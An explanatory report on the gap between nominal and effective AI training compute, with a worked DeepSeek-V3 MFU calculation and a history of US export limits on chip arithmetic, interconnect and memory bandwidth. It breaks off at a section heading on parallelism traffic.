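# Interconnect and memory-bandwidth limits, and the gap between nominal and effective training compute

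## What do nominal and effective training compute mean?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have fractional parts. FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations a chip does each second. The larger language models of the past few years each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and forecasters and lawmakers use the count as a rough gauge of a model's scale.

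Outsiders can seldom count the operations in a training run directly, so they estimate them by multiplying the number of chips, the peak FLOP/s on the chip's specification sheet, and the running time. The result is the run's nominal training compute, which is what the chips would have done if every arithmetic unit had worked without a break. Real runs do much less, often under half, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Effective training compute is the FLOP that went into the model's own calculations.

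The gap between nominal and effective training compute became a policy matter when the United States began to restrict the AI chips that companies may sell to China. Some of those restrictions limited how fast chips could move data but not how fast they could do arithmetic. The H800, which Nvidia made to comply with them, has the same peak rate for AI arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 but less than half the bandwidth to other chips in its server. A thousand H800s therefore supply the same nominal compute as a thousand H100s but may supply less effective compute.

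### The parts of a training cluster

An AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does most of its work in arithmetic units that multiply matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The chip's peak rate depends on how many bits each number takes up. In BF16, a 16-bit format common in training, the H100 peaks at 989.4 trillion operations per second (TFLOP/s), the value *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses. The 8-bit format FP8 roughly doubles the rate but is less precise.

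A chip's arithmetic units can only multiply numbers that have reached them. A model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its intermediate results are stored in memory attached to the chip, usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The rate at which the chip can read and write this memory, called memory bandwidth, is one limit on how fast the chip can work.

Large models do not fit on one chip, so data also has to travel between chips. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2,048 H800s on which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3. Each server holds eight chips, connected by Nvidia's NVLink, which carries 200 GB/s per chip in each direction. That is 400 GB/s counting both directions, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. Between servers, data travels over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, with one adapter per chip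 that carries 50 GB/s in each direction. Engineers call the fast links the scale-up network and the slower one the scale-out network. The scale-up network can extend beyond one server. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training on racks in which NVLink joins 72 chips at 1.8 TB/s each, counting both directions.

A BF16 number takes two bytes, so an H800 can send 25 billion of them a second to another server. It can do nearly 40,000 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to send one number this way, and about 10,000 in the time it takes to send one over NVLink. Training works only because each number that arrives is used in many multiplications.

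### What a training step does

Language models learn from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each training step, the cluster runs a batch of text through the model to predict each next token (the forward pass). It then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change to improve the predictions (the backward pass). The chips then combine their results and update the weights.

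For most of its training run, DeepSeek-V3 used batches of 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens each, according to its technical report (DeepSeek, 2024). That is about 63 million tokens per step, and each step took just under 20 seconds. No chip held the whole model, so the chips had to exchange intermediate results during each pass as well as combine their results at the end.

It is possible to work out how much arithmetic a step needs from the model's design alone. In the forward pass each weight costs two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies these out to the usual rule of thumb: six FLOP per weight per token. A further term covers attention, the part of the model in which each token draws on the other tokens in the sequence, and this term grows with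 sequence length. The standard formula, which Google's researchers introduced with their PaLM model in 2022, is

FLOP per token = 6N + 12LHQT

where N is the number of weights, L the number of layers, H the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation), Q the size of each head and T the sequence length. In a mixture-of-experts model, such as DeepSeek-V3, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and N covers only the weights that a token actually uses.

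### The definitions

With a FLOP count per token in hand, effective compute is that count times the number of tokens. The ratio between effective and nominal compute has a name, model FLOPs utilization or MFU, and the two quantities fit together like this:

nominal compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × running time

effective compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × running time × MFU

Effective compute excludes much of the work a busy chip does. For example, many developers save memory by discarding intermediate results after the forward pass and recalculating them in the backward pass, but only the first calculation counts. Effective compute as used here also excludes improvements in algorithms, although some authors include them. A developer who reaches the same quality with half the tokens has therefore halved the effective compute.

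MFU can be calculated without access to the machine, from the model's architecture, the tokens per second and the specification sheet, which is why *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) calls it a software-defined metric. It is easy to confuse with "GPU utilization", the percentage that monitoring tools display. When memory is the bottleneck, GPU utilization may stay high while MFU drops.

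### A worked example: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek published enough about its run for an outsider to redo the sum. Zhao and colleagues, who work at the company, give a throughput of 272.8 billion tokens a day and a cost of about 250 GFLOP (250 billion operations) per token. Then:

272.8 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 2,048 chips ≈ 1,540 tokens per second per chip

1,540 tokens per second × 250 GFLOP per token ≈ 385 TFLOP/s per chip

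385 TFLOP/s ÷ 989 TFLOP/s ≈ 39%

These match the reported 385 TFLOP/s and 38.94%. Dividing 385 TFLOP/s by 38.94% gives 989 TFLOP/s, the peak of an H100. The H800's slower links do not affect the nominal figure.

The inputs are also consistent with DeepSeek's other numbers. A step of 19.926 seconds allows 4,336 steps a day, which at 15,360 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step is 272.8 billion tokens a day. Each token uses about 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights. At six FLOP per weight, that is 222 GFLOP per token, and attention accounts for most of the remaining 28 GFLOP.

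The reported GPU-hours are also consistent with a rate of 272.8 billion tokens a day, but they are weaker evidence than they look. At that rate, a trillion tokens takes 3.67 days, and DeepSeek states that each trillion took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the cluster. It also reports that the whole pre-training run (the main phase, before the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant) covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million GPU-hours. That total is exactly 14.8 times 180,000, so DeepSeek seems to have calculated it from the rate rather than measured it independently, and it may leave out time when the cluster was idle.

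If the GPU-hours are accurate, the run's nominal compute was about 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the GPUs' peak BF16 rate. Its effective compute was 14.8 trillion tokens times 250 GFLOP per token, or 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same loss is visible within a single step. At peak BF16 speed, 2,048 chips could have done one step's arithmetic in about 7.8 seconds, but the step took 19.9. In Zhao and colleagues' timings, about 2 seconds of the step went to "bubbles", when some chips wait for others to hand over their part of the work, and 0.3 seconds went to the weight update. Nearly all the rest of the shortfall is inside the forward and backward passes, which run well below peak. The shortfall would probably have been larger if DeepSeek had not designed both the model and its software around the H800's slow links.

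### Why the percentage depends on convention

The 39% is one of several defensible figures for the same run. Zhao and colleagues report two, which differ only in how they count attention, not in what the chips did. When a language model trains, each token may draw only on the tokens before it. In a square table of the attention calculation, with a row and a column for every token, only the lower triangle is therefore needed. Counting that triangle alone gives 385 TFLOP/s and 38.9%. Some widely used training software counts the whole square by convention, which gives 432 TFLOP/s and 43.7%.

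The size of the difference follows from the model's dimensions. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 attention heads each. The heads compare vectors of 192 numbers and combine vectors of 128, so the attention term is 6 × 61 × 128 × (192 + 128) × 4,096, or about 61 GFLOP per token for the square and 31 for the triangle. Adding the other half of the square, also about 31, to 250 gives 281 GFLOP per token. At 1,540 tokens per second, that matches the reported 432 TFLOP/s to within rounding.

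The choice of denominator makes a bigger difference. Both published percentages use the BF16 peak, but DeepSeek ran most of the heavy matrix multiplication in FP8, which the company notes is in theory twice as fast. Measured against the FP8 peak, both percentages would be half as large.

| What counts as the model's arithmetic | Achieved rate per chip | Share of BF16 peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|
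| Lower triangle of attention | 385 TFLOP/s | 38.9% | about 19.5% |
| Whole attention square | 432 TFLOP/s | 43.7% | about 21.9% |

The fairest denominator would match the number format of each operation rather than use a single peak, because DeepSeek kept attention itself, the output layer and a few other parts in higher precision. A rough calculation on that basis gives about 22% for the lower-triangle count. The BF16 figure is still useful for comparing throughput with developers who train in BF16, but part of DeepSeek's 39% comes from using lower-precision numbers.

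Developers also differ in what they count. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) leaves the weights of the input embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, out of N. Reflection AI omits attention, which made little difference because attention was only about 2% of its model's operations. Omitting attention would lower DeepSeek-V3's figure from 39% to about 34%.

A chip's advertised peak can differ from the fastest rate a program can reach. *LLMQ* (2025) timed a single large matrix multiplication, about the easiest workload to run near peak, on Nvidia's L40S. The chip reached about 270 TFLOP/s, three quarters of the advertised 362. A consumer card, the 5060 Ti, reached 108% of its advertised peak in the same test. A reported MFU therefore depends on which peak is used. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) averaged 558 TFLOP/s on each H100, which is 56% of the specification-sheet peak but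 70% of 794.5 TFLOP/s, an estimate of the fastest matrix multiplication that an H100 achieves in practice.

An MFU is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its number format and how it counts attention operations, and a difference of a few percentage points between two developers may come only from different conventions. The achieved rate in TFLOP/s per chip is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the choice of peak rate, but it still depends on how attention is counted.

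### Time lost to failures and restarts

MFU measures how fast a cluster computes while it is running, but large clusters also stop. The chips in a run normally work in step, so one faulty GPU can force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy, or checkpoint, and lose the work done since. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions, 419 of them unexpected, in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s. Automation handled nearly all of them, and Meta still kept more than 90% of elapsed time productive.

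Most developers track this loss separately. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, set out the scheme that Google uses for its own chips. It multiplies the share of time in which a job has all the hardware it needs, the share of that time in which the job makes progress, and a measure of how close the running program comes to its ideal speed. MFU belongs with the last of these factors. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) uses a single ratio of productive time to available time and counts waiting in a queue as lost. If one wants effective compute from calendar days, the formula needs the extra factor, often called goodput:

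effective compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × calendar time × goodput × MFU

Reflection AI's report on Beam, another mixture-of-experts model, gives all the relevant figures. The company trained Beam on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days. In steady running, MFU was 21% of the BF16 peak. The job recovered 103 times, with a median of 9.7 minutes before the first new step. Goodput was 77% over the whole period, which includes 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for other things. After each restart, speed recovered slowly, taking a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its plateau. Reflection counted this slowdown in MFU rather than goodput. Averaged over all the steps that ran, MFU was 18%.

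Multiplying 18% by 77% gives about 14% of the chips' peak BF16 compute over the 21.9 days. The 23.8 trillion tokens and 23.4 billion active weights that Reflection reports give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 13% of peak, which is close to the first estimate. Multiplying the headline 21% by calendar time would overstate the effective compute by half or more.

DeepSeek's 39% corresponds to Reflection's steady 21%, since both describe the cluster while it is running at full speed. DeepSeek reports that it never had to roll back to an earlier point in training and had no loss spike (a sudden worsening of predictions) that it could not recover from. This indicates that the learning process was stable, but not how often hardware problems stopped the job.

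### Loss on unrestricted chips

Beam used only about a fifth of the BF16 peak, even though it ran on some of the fastest chips and links that Nvidia sells and faced no export restrictions. Meta reports 38–43% utilization for Llama 3 on H100s. Small clusters also fall short of peak. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of small Romanian language models, reached 48–52% for its mid-sized members on four H100s, and much less for the smallest and largest.

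At an MFU of 39%, DeepSeek lost 61% of its nominal compute, but most of that would have been lost on any chip and can't be attributed to export rules. The loss due to export rules depends on the difference between the MFU a developer gets on the restricted chip and the MFU it would have got on the unrestricted one. If a restriction lowers MFU from 40% to 30%, the developer loses a quarter of its effective compute. It can make that up with a third more time, or with a third more chips, assuming the extra chips don't lower MFU further.

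Comparing two developers' published figures is a poor way to find that difference. DeepSeek's 39% on H800s is similar to Meta's 38–43% on H100s despite the H800's slower links, but the two figures differ in other ways too. Llama 3 is a dense model, in which every token uses every weight, so it does not need the constant traffic between chips that a mixture of experts does. DeepSeek's figure is also raised by measuring FP8 arithmetic against a BF16 peak. Software affects MFU even when the hardware is the same. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ForgeTrain*, had AI coding agents write purpose-built training software for seven combinations of model and chip, some on H100s and some on Huawei's Ascend 910. MFU was between 4.7% and 33.2% higher than with established software on the same hardware.

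## Which chip attributes have US export rules limited?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, requires companies to get a license to sell chips to China if the chips' specifications exceed certain numerical limits. License applications for these chips have usually met a "presumption of denial". BIS has several times changed which specifications it limits. It has always limited arithmetic performance, but it limited the chip-to-chip bandwidth of the fastest chips for only about a year, and it began limiting memory bandwidth only at the end of 2024. Nvidia redesigned its chips for China to fit the limits in force each time, so the parts of those chips that are slow have depended on which specifications BIS limited.

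### How BIS measures arithmetic

Since October 2023 BIS has measured a chip's arithmetic by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication followed by one addition), in trillions per second. The TPP formula doubles this rate because specification sheets count the multiplication and the addition separately. For an AI chip, TPP is therefore the advertised peak in TFLOP/s times the number of bits in the format. An H100 does 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824. In FP8 it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. If two formats give different results, the higher one counts. BIS ignores the faster rates manufacturers advertise for sparse matrices, where the chip can skip multiplications by zero.

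The table covers the Nvidia chips most relevant here, in the versions made for eight-chip servers. The specifications come from Nvidia, except for the H800's link speed, and TPP is calculated from peak BF16 performance.

| Chip | Peak BF16 (TFLOP/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | NVLink, both directions (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 2,039 | 400 |
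| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | 900 |

Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China. The A800 and H800 match the A100 and H100 in every column but the last. The H20 has the H100's full NVLink speed and more memory bandwidth, but 15% of its arithmetic speed.

### October 2022: arithmetic and chip-to-chip bandwidth together

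The US government first acted in August 2022, when it told Nvidia and AMD by letter that they needed licenses to sell their fastest data-center chips to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered the A100, the H100 and any future chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip speed.

BIS released a public rule on October 7, 2022, and its chip limits took effect on October 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created a new entry, numbered 3A090, on the Commerce Control List, the official list of goods that may need a license. A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met both of these conditions:

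- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB/s or more. This figure added up all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions but left out traffic with "volatile memories", which include HBM.
- Its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length of each operation, was 4,800 or more.

Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, explained the limits more simply in a briefing that month (Kendler 2022, *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*). She said the restrictions applied only to chips that exceeded 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and could also send data to other chips at 600 GB/s. The A100 just exceeds the first limit, at 312 trillion, and its NVLink connections alone reach 600 GB/s.

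Kendler told the briefing that BIS had aimed only at the chips of greatest national security concern, to limit the effect on ordinary commerce. A bandwidth condition fits that aim because it excluded gaming cards, which can do a great deal of arithmetic but lack the fast links needed to join many of them into one training cluster.

The rule also set a second, much lower set of limits in entry 3A991, which covers any chip with at least 8 trillion operations per second or at least 150 GB/s of chip-to-chip transfer. This entry requires a license for only a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and did not stop sales to China.

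### How the A800 and H800 avoided the limit

Because 3A090 required both conditions, it did not cover a chip that missed either one. Nvidia chose to reduce interconnect bandwidth. The A800, released in November 2022, the month after the rule, had the A100's arithmetic and memory but only 400 GB/s of NVLink. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's arithmetic and memory but slower links. Its TPP was still more than three times the rule's threshold.

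The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate, so a software cap on the links would not have exempted a chip if the buyer could remove it. Nvidia told Reuters at the time that customers could not program the A800 to exceed the limit.

The rule counted PCIe bandwidth as well as NVLink bandwidth. PCIe is the general-purpose connection between a GPU and the rest of its server, including its network adapter. Counting both directions, PCIe adds 64 GB/s on the A800 and 128 GB/s on the H800. This brings their totals to 464 GB/s and 528 GB/s, both under the 600 GB/s threshold. The H100's total is 1,028 GB/s.

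Press reports disagree on the speed of the H800's links, giving roughly 300, 400 or 450 GB/s. The best evidence is the two-way figure of 400 GB/s from Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek, who trained on these chips. One-way figures are half as large, so comparing the H100's one-way 450 GB/s with the H800's two-way 400 GB/s would make the cut look small when it was actually 56%.

The hardware also makes 400 GB/s plausible. NVLink on these generations consists of separate links that each carry 50 GB/s, counting both directions. The A100 has 12 links and the H100 has 18, and eight links give 400 GB/s. The rule alone doesn't imply 400 GB/s, since nine links plus PCIe would have totaled 578 GB/s, which is also legal.

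### October 2023: bandwidth out, performance density in

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) announced a revision that removed the transfer rate from 3A090, so a chip now needed a license based on its arithmetic performance alone. The A800, with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,992, exceeded the 4,800 threshold, and the H800 far exceeded it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release for the revision, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), briefly attributes the decision to drop bandwidth to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the first rule had affected national security. BIS was more specific in the preamble to the rule, where it wrote that after the first year it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability"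 to the controlled ones. It did not name the chips in that passage, but the description fits Nvidia's H800 and L40S. The L40S has no NVLink and a BF16 peak of 362 TFLOP/s, for a TPP of 5,792.

If BIS was right about "nearly comparable", reducing interconnect bandwidth had done little to hinder Chinese developers. But the rule includes no measurement to support the claim, and BIS did not specify the cluster size or type of model.

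#### What the commenters asked

BIS received 43 relevant public comments on the 2022 rule, and several concerned how 3A090 measured chips. One commenter noted that the rule did not define "operations" and that the industry had no consistent definition either. Under the 2022 text, an operation's bit length was that of its longest input or output. A chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers and adds the products into a 32-bit running total could arguably count at 8 bits or at 32, a fourfold difference. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. The TPP formula removes the ambiguity by counting only multiply-accumulate operations and taking the bit length from the numbers being multiplied.

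Another commenter worried that the definition, which also included operations that only manipulate bits, might cover the chips in network routers and switches. BIS replied that it had never meant to control telecommunications equipment. Another comment concerned programmable chips, which have no fixed calculating ability until someone configures them. BIS considered writing a practical manual for such cases with its industry advisory committee, then decided to simplify the rule's text instead.

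In an answer accompanying the rule, BIS told a commenter who wanted a clearer definition of the two-way transfer rate that it was retaining this parameter in the revised 3A090. However, the revised entry does not contain the parameter, and the press release confirms its removal. The rate remains only in the low-level entry 3A991, at 150 GB/s. BIS's answer probably dates from an earlier draft, and exporters must follow the text of the entry.

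#### Performance density

A limit on the arithmetic of one chip invites an obvious response, which is to sell more and smaller chips. BIS gave this as its reason for adding a second measure:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area is the area, in square millimeters, of the logic dies made with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which all leading AI chips use.

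Suppose a designer cut an H100, whose die measures 814 mm², into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,956, below 4,800, but its performance density would still be 19.4 because its area would also be a quarter of the H100's. All four would need a license under the 2023 rule, which covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of exactly 4,800 would have that density if its die measured about 811 mm², close to the size of the A100's.

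BIS set two tiers of control for data-center chips:

- The upper tier, 3A090.a, covers a TPP of 4,800 or more at any density. It also covers a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density of 5.92 or more.
- The lower tier, 3A090.b, covers a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers a TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Exporters of lower-tier chips could notify BIS before shipping to China, and the government had 25 days to decide whether the sale needed a license.

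Without the bandwidth condition, the rule could also cover gaming cards, which the 2022 rule had excluded because of their slow links. BIS therefore exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. It let sellers of faster consumer cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 with a TPP of about 5,300, use the notification procedure.

The rule generally took effect on November 17, 2023, but Nvidia told investors that the government had applied the requirement to its data-center chips immediately, on October 23. Nvidia could therefore sell the A800 freely for about a year, and the H800 for only part of that year.

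### The H20, built for the 2023 limits

Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 is just over 1% below the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls into that tier if its density is at least 3.2. The H20 appears to use the same 814 mm² die as the H100, which would give it a density of 2.9, below that limit.

The 2023 limits covered only arithmetic performance and silicon area, so Nvidia had no reason to slow anything else. It cut the H20's arithmetic performance but gave it the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth and 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The H800, by contrast, kept its arithmetic performance but had slower links. The H20 is weak for training, but its fast memory makes it much better suited to running trained models.

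### December 2024 and April 2025: memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first limited memory in December 2024, starting with the memory component itself. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024), published on December 5, added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to 3A090 as a separate paragraph, 3A090.c. HBM comes in stacks of memory dies that a chip maker mounts next to its processor. The rule requires a license for stacks with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimeter of area. A stack of HBM2E, a generation already several years old, delivers roughly 460 GB/s from about 110 mm², or about 4 GB/s per square millimeter. The limit was low enough to cover the HBM that manufacturers were producing at the time.

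This control targeted Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which need to buy HBM for their own processors. It did not apply to HBM already mounted beside a processor, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20, which includes HBM.

The government closed that route in April 2025 with another letter. Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing on April 15 that officials had told it on April 9 that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

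The filing marks a change in the controls, because the government restricted the H20 for its ability to move data even though the chip was legal under every published threshold for arithmetic. Unlike the TPP limit, the new limit did not appear as a number on the Commerce Control List, so the H20's own specifications, 4,000 GB/s to memory and 900 GB/s over NVLink, became the reference for other manufacturers. The restriction did not last in its original form. In July 2025, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that H20 licenses would be granted.

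### Checking the specifications

All these limits depend on someone reporting a chip's specifications truthfully. Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, the relevant rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. That is easy to check for an Nvidia chip, but harder when a little-known company asks a foundry (a contract chip manufacturer) to produce its design, because the foundry may not know what the finished chip can do.

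The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published on January 16, addressed foundries and the companies that package and test chips. It presumed that a logic chip made with an advanced process belonged in 3A090.a unless the parties could show otherwise. One way to do so was for a trusted company to attest that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Transistor count thus served as a proxy for TPP that a foundry or packaging company could judge from the chip.

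### January 2026: arithmetic and memory bandwidth together

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on January 15, 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau. Exporters still need a license for these chips. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s.

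Total DRAM bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its dynamic random-access memory, the ordinary working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is one kind of DRAM. The definition also includes memory outside the chip's package, so a designer can't avoid the limit by moving some of the memory there.

BIS gave Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 is well under both limits, with a TPP of 15,824 and 4,800 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The MI325X is much closer to them, with a TPP of about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-center chips exceed both limits, with a TPP well above 30,000 and about 8,000 GB/s.

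In 2022, BIS restricted a chip only if it exceeded both thresholds, but in 2026 it will consider a sale only if the chip stays under both. Cutting one specification therefore no longer makes a chip eligible for consideration if the other is too high. For example, a hypothetical Blackwell chip with half the arithmetic performance would also need slower memory to be eligible.

The 2026 rule requires applicants to report their chip's "interconnect bandwidth" but sets no limit on it. BIS defines this as the two-way transfer rate over all inputs and outputs, including the connection to the server but excluding connections between dies in the same package. The definition is close to the 2022 measure, with more of the detail that the 2022 commenter had requested. Because there is no limit, an H200 can go to China with its full 900 GB/s of NVLink, more than twice what the H800 had.

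The applicant must also have an independent laboratory in the United States test samples from each shipment to confirm the chip's TPP, memory capacity and bandwidth. The applicant must certify that the sale will not delay orders from American customers, and must describe how the buyer will keep out military users and unauthorized remote users.

One condition of case-by-case review is that a company may not ship more total TPP of a product to China than half of what it has shipped of the same product to customers in the United States. A version made only for China, as the A800, H800 and H20 were, would have no American sales and so could not qualify.

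### November 2026: the total a customer can use

The limits described so far apply to a chip regardless of who owns it, so a Chinese company could avoid them all by renting time on chips in another country. The 2023 rule had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not make clear whether renting counted. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and other Southeast Asian countries became large importers of AI chips in these years, partly to serve Chinese customers. BIS's own guidance had encouraged the view that this was legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that the agency had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

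BIS had tried to limit totals once before, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) summarizes the rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, except for small orders up to a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year for each buyer, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

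The replacement rule came out on November 16, 2026, and took effect three days later. It requires a company to get a license before sending advanced chips to a data center anywhere if the company knows that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the chips' TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The National Law Review (2026) notes that HBM sold on its own is outside this control, and that the requirement can reach chips already installed abroad if their use changes. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license.

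Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS adds together "linked data centers", meaning separate sites whose networks let them operate as one pool, so splitting chips among them does not help avoid the limits. The firm also reports BIS's position that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already covered some rentals, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a data center's computing capacity. On that view, some companies that thought they were complying had broken the rules, and BIS advises them to disclose the violations. The new rule exempts computing used exclusively for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that rank products in online shops, if someone files a report with BIS.

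Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 758 H800s, because the sum does not include the links between chips. At 16 bits, the limit corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At that peak rate, a customer would need about five months to perform the 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of nominal compute in DeepSeek-V3's pre-training run.

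## Why does lower chip-to-chip bandwidth leave arithmetic unused?

Slower links leave arithmetic unused because chips wait longer for each other's results. The loss depends on how the developer divides the training work, because some divisions need communication once per step and others several times in every layer. Developers keep the most frequent traffic on NVLink, which is slower on the A800 and H800.

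### All-reduce and all-to-all

Chips mostly communicate in groups, following a few fixed patterns. In an all-reduce, every chip starts with its own list of numbers and ends with the sum of all the lists. Suppose four chips each hold a list of M bytes. If each chip sent its whole list to the other three, it would send 3M bytes. The usual method, a ring, needs half as much. Each chip cuts its list into four chunks and passes one chunk at a time to its neighbor, which adds its own numbers to it. After three rounds each chip holds a quarter of the finished sum, and three more rounds pass the finished quarters along until every chip has all of them. Each chip has then sent six chunks, or 1.5M bytes. For a group of p chips:

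bytes each chip sends = 2 × (p − 1)/p × M

This never exceeds 2M, however large the group is. In *The Life of a Token*, a tutorial on the network traffic of training, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out that the ring takes 2(p − 1) rounds, each with a fixed startup delay. For small messages, these delays matter more than the bandwidth, so software often arranges the chips in a tree, which needs fewer rounds.

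In an all-to-all among p chips, each chip has a different piece of data for each of the others, and the chips don't add the pieces together. If the pieces are of equal size, each chip sends (p − 1)/p of its data and keeps the rest.

### Four ways to split the work

In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips has a full copy of the model and trains on different text. After the backward pass, the copies have different gradients, which determine how far to move each weight. An all-reduce adds the gradients so that every copy makes the same update. The all-reduce happens once per step, however much text the step contains, and usually runs over the scale-out network.

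Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. The chip runs a small part of the batch (a microbatch) through its layers and sends the result to the chip with the next layers. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Each message goes to only one other chip, so the scale-out network can usually handle it. The disadvantage is idle time, called the bubble, because the last stages have nothing to do at the start of a step and finish early at its end. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, calculate that with p stages and m microbatches the bubble adds a fraction (p − 1)/m to the ideal computing time.

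Tensor parallelism splits each layer's matrices across a group of chips. A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each ends with a matrix multiplication. Each chip can compute only part of the result, so the group has to add the parts together with an all-reduce after each block. The backward pass needs two more all-reduces, which makes four per layer. If the developer saves memory by recalculating intermediate results, there are six, according to *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024). This traffic is so frequent that developers normally keep each tensor-parallel group inside one server, where NVLink connects the chips.

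Expert parallelism puts the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. After attention, each token has to reach the chips that hold its experts, and the results have to come back. That takes two all-to-alls per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The experts of a large model often fill more than one server, so this traffic can use both the network within servers and the network between them.

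The table gives the number of bytes each chip sends per step when the data is in BF16. The model's width, h, is how many numbers represent one token inside the model. N is the number of weights on the chip, L is the number of layers the chip works on, n is the number of tokens it works on per step, and K is the number of experts each token uses. In tensor parallelism, all the chips in a group work on the same n tokens.

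| Kind of parallelism | What travels | When | Bytes each chip sends per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients of the weights | Once per step | 4N(p − 1)/p |
| Pipeline | Results at the edge of a stage, and their gradients | Twice per microbatch | 4nh (for a middle stage) |
| Tensor | Partial results inside each layer | Four times per layer | 16nhL(p − 1)/p |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to and from experts | Four times per layer | 8KnhL(p − 1)/p |

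### How much each kind sends in practice

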